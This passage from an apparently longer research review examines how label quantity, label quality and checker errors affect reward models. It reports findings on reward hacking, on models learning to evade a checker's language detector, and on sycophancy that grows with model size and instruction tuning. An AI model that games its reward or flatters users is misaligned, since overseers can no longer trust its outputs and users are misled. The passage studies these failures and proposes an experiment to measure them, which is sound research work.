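Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to split a fixed labelling budget between good and poor labels. They used yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, much like those in the OpenAI experiments. The poor labels came from a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and the good ones were the datasets' own answers. They priced a good label at $1 and a poor one at 10 cents, then trained Llama-3 8B on the poor labels before the good ones. The table shows the mix that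 worked best at each budget.

| Budget | Poor labels in the best mix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a budget of $65, buying 650 poor labels worked better than buying 65 good ones. Poor labels are right often enough to move the model in the right direction, which matters most at first. Once the model has learned most of what it can from them, it is better to spend the money on accurate labels. With a large enough budget, it was best to buy no poor labels.

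These figures don't show whether poor labels eventually do harm. Each accuracy is the best that any mix within the budget achieved, so a mix with too many poor labels would not appear. The poor labels also came from a small model, not from people.

The researchers improved the method by putting two solved examples into each prompt before training. At $65, this raised accuracy from 70% to 75%. The quality of the labels on those examples hardly mattered, although label quality mattered a great deal in the fine-tuning. The examples probably helped by showing the model which task it was facing, which fits the idea that it already knew much of what it needed.

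The evidence suggests that results improve steadily as label quality rises. For training a model to learn the goal rather than the judging process, a modest number of careful labels looks better than a large number of hurried ones, provided that careful raters avoid the mistakes that hurried raters share.

### Mistakes that do more or less damage

An accuracy figure counts every wrong label as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show mathematically that in reinforcement learning some wrong rewards do no harm and a few even help. In the simplest version of their model, training changes the internal score behind an answer's probability at the rate

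π × (r − V)

where π is the answer's current probability, r is its reward and V is the average reward of the model's answers. An answer gains ground when its reward is above average, and it gains faster if the model already gives it often.

Suppose a model gives a bad answer 80% of the time, a mediocre one 19% and an excellent one 1%, and that the correct rewards for these are 0, 0.6 and 1. The average reward is 0.124. The model's score for the mediocre answer rises at a rate of 0.19 × 0.476, or about 0.090, while its score for the excellent one rises at 0.01 × 0.876, or about 0.009. Training therefore moves the model towards the mediocre answer, and it can stay there for a very long time. A grader who mistakenly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0 helps the model, because its score for that answer starts to fall slightly and its score for the excellent answer rises fastest.

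A wrong reward also makes little difference if it stays below the average reward, or if the model would almost never give the answer being rewarded. The damage comes from high rewards for bad answers that the model already gives fairly often. This supports Simplicia's view of threats and bribes, because a pretrained assistant hardly ever produces them, though the mathematical guarantee weakens as training gets longer. It is less reassuring about flattery, which is common from the start.

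The theory covers a single prompt and a simplified kind of model. Shang and colleagues tested its usefulness by grading reward models by how harmful their errors should be, instead of how many they made. The new grades usually predicted a language model's performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

Related work on automatic checkers distinguishes false positives, in which a checker accepts a wrong answer, from false negatives, in which it rejects a right one. *Checking the Checkers* gives a formula in which both errors weaken the useful training signal equally. If a checker accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, the signal shrinks to 1 − a − b of its full strength, so a 10% rate of either error alone would leave 90%.

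*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared two kinds of checker error by deliberately adding them while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 48.4% when no errors were added, 47.8% when the checker rejected 10% of right answers, and 46.8% when it accepted 10% of wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers lowered the score more than twice as much as rejecting right ones, though both effects were small.

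Those errors were random, whereas real checkers tend to make the same errors repeatedly. If a set of tests for a program misses a bug, it accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier evidence that random errors in up to 15% of verdicts do little harm to training, and argues that this finding doesn't carry over to persistent false positives.

Persistent false negatives can do surprisingly little harm to training. In one experiment, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a checker that rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost every correct answer. Training started slowly but then worked. A Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese, while an OLMo model added repetitive English words that confused the checker's language detector. Both models learned to solve the problems as well as evade the checker, because they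 had to do both to earn a reward. However, if a checker rejects every answer on a subject, the model can learn nothing about that subject.

It is too early to conclude that false positives are generally worse than false negatives. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says that its results don't establish this, because it had only one training run for each checker. False negatives may also do more total damage in mathematics, where *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that they are especially common because simple checkers reject valid answers in an unexpected form.

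When raters compare two answers and pick a flattering falsehood, they both accept a wrong answer and reject a right one. If most raters do this, the error is as persistent as one caused by a missing test.

### Larger and more capable models

Extra capability can go into the reward model or into the model that writes the answers, and a larger reward model helps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score reached a higher peak with larger reward models, mainly because β shrank. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, a larger gain than doubling the number of labels gave.

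Making the answering model larger changed little. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which is too few to establish a trend. The larger model started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, and the small reward model's scores were too high by almost the same amount for both.

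Other findings are mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists one study in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion, and another in which more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards, raising their measured reward while their true reward fell. These results may be compatible. In the first study, the models learned preferences directly from comparisons, so a more capable model could learn them better. In the second, the flaw was built into the reward, so a more capable agent could only get better at finding it. A more capable model trained on human ratings with a systematic error could both learn the preferences better and get better at finding the error.

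Of the human weaknesses, sycophancy has been measured across model sizes for the longest. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports the same trend in Google's PaLM models, using questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no agreed answer. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the model with 8 billion parameters to the one with 62 billion, and by another 10.0% from there to the one with 540 billion. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions increased it further at every size.

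The increase with model size is weak evidence that larger models find more of their raters' mistakes. It appeared in PaLM before any instruction tuning, so those models had probably learned from ordinary text that people's answers tend to match the views they have just expressed, a pattern that helps in predicting text.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of models from five families, taken at different stages of training. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in its prompt, and ranked sources by reliability in the same order as the assistants later made from it. Dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every version with later training. The first form of sycophancy therefore seems to come from pretraining and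 the second from the later stages, though those stages include training on written examples as well as on preferences.

Yao and colleagues compared stages of training rather than model sizes, so their results neither confirm nor reverse the earlier trend. The 14 assistants that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested differ in training as well as size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. But some of the recent ones hardly ever wrongly agreed with users, so greater capability doesn't make sycophancy unavoidable.

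More capable models seem to need fewer labels. In a test on exam questions, Mallen and Belrose found that 256 or even 1,024 good labels didn't reliably elicit the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, while the same numbers elicited most of the knowledge in Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten examples, although OpenAI had already trained it to answer questions, which may explain much of its accuracy.

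The upper edge may move down too. In the OpenAI experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but humans did not make those mistakes. These studies therefore show no clear pattern as capability increases, and none of them measured whether the upper edge falls faster than the lower one, which would be the most important result.

### An experiment that measures both goal and process

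Some experiments have come close to testing the window directly, but none of them varies the amount of information in human labels while separately measuring a model's use of the goal and its use of the judging process. Burns and colleagues measured both accuracy and copying, but their supervisors were small models or artificial rules. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of labels over a wide range, but their judge's preferences were the goal, so there was no separate process to detect. Geva and colleagues used human data, but they did not vary the amount to see when their model began to pick up the writers' habits.

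Researchers could run such an experiment by hiring people to compare pairs of answers to questions with a checked answer key, allowing three minutes for each pair. In 5% of the pairs, the wrong answer would cite impressive sources and the right one would cite none. Researchers would need a pilot to confirm that most raters choose the wrong answer in these trap pairs, and to identify a second, unrelated weakness in the raters, such as missing a mistake in the last line of a long calculation. No training pair would involve the second weakness.

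The raters would supply 30,000 comparisons, far fewer than InstructGPT's reward model had. The researchers would then train reward models under these conditions:

- **Number of labels:** 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 or 30,000 comparisons. A window as wide as the one in the worked example would contain two of these sizes.
- **Pattern of mistakes:** the raters' own labels, the same number of mistakes moved to randomly chosen pairs, or labels from the answer key.
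- **Capability:** three sizes of model from one family, and two earlier pretraining checkpoints of the largest. Comparing the checkpoints would show the effect of pretraining without a change in size.

This gives 90 combinations, each needing a few repeats. Researchers should run the reward models directly on the test pairs before optimising answers against the models. Otherwise the fall that Gao and colleagues measured could be mistaken for the upper edge of the window.

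Three scores would help tell the possibilities apart. Accuracy on ordinary new pairs, with length and fluency balanced, would measure use of the goal. The share of trap pairs on which a model chooses the raters' wrong answer would measure copying. The share of such choices on pairs involving the second weakness would test whether the model has learned more generally what raters miss. Hard questions may also cause wrong answers, so researchers should subtract the score of a model trained on the answer key from each of the last two scores. With 400 test pairs of each type, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall of ten points.

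| View | Right answers on trap pairs as labels increase | Pairs with the second weakness | Effect of more pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window exists | Rise, then fall | No extra errors until after the fall | The rise comes with fewer labels |
| Simplicia: the model learns the goal | Rise and stay high | No extra errors | More right answers on traps |
| Doomimir: the model learns the raters' mistakes | Little or no rise, then fall | Extra errors, which grow with the number of labels | The fall comes with fewer labels |
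| The model learns only surface cues | Fall once it has seen enough traps | No extra errors | Little change |

The version with randomly placed mistakes serves as a control. If accuracy on the trap pairs falls when the model is trained on the raters' own labels but not when it is trained on that version, the pattern of the mistakes caused the fall, not their number. If both curves keep rising up to 30,000 comparisons, the upper edge lies beyond the size of many real datasets, at least for this weakness.

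A narrow window would show up as a peak at only one or two label counts. If the peak widens with more pretraining, the right number of labels will be easier to find for better models. If it narrows, a developer who found the right number for one model could miss it with the next.
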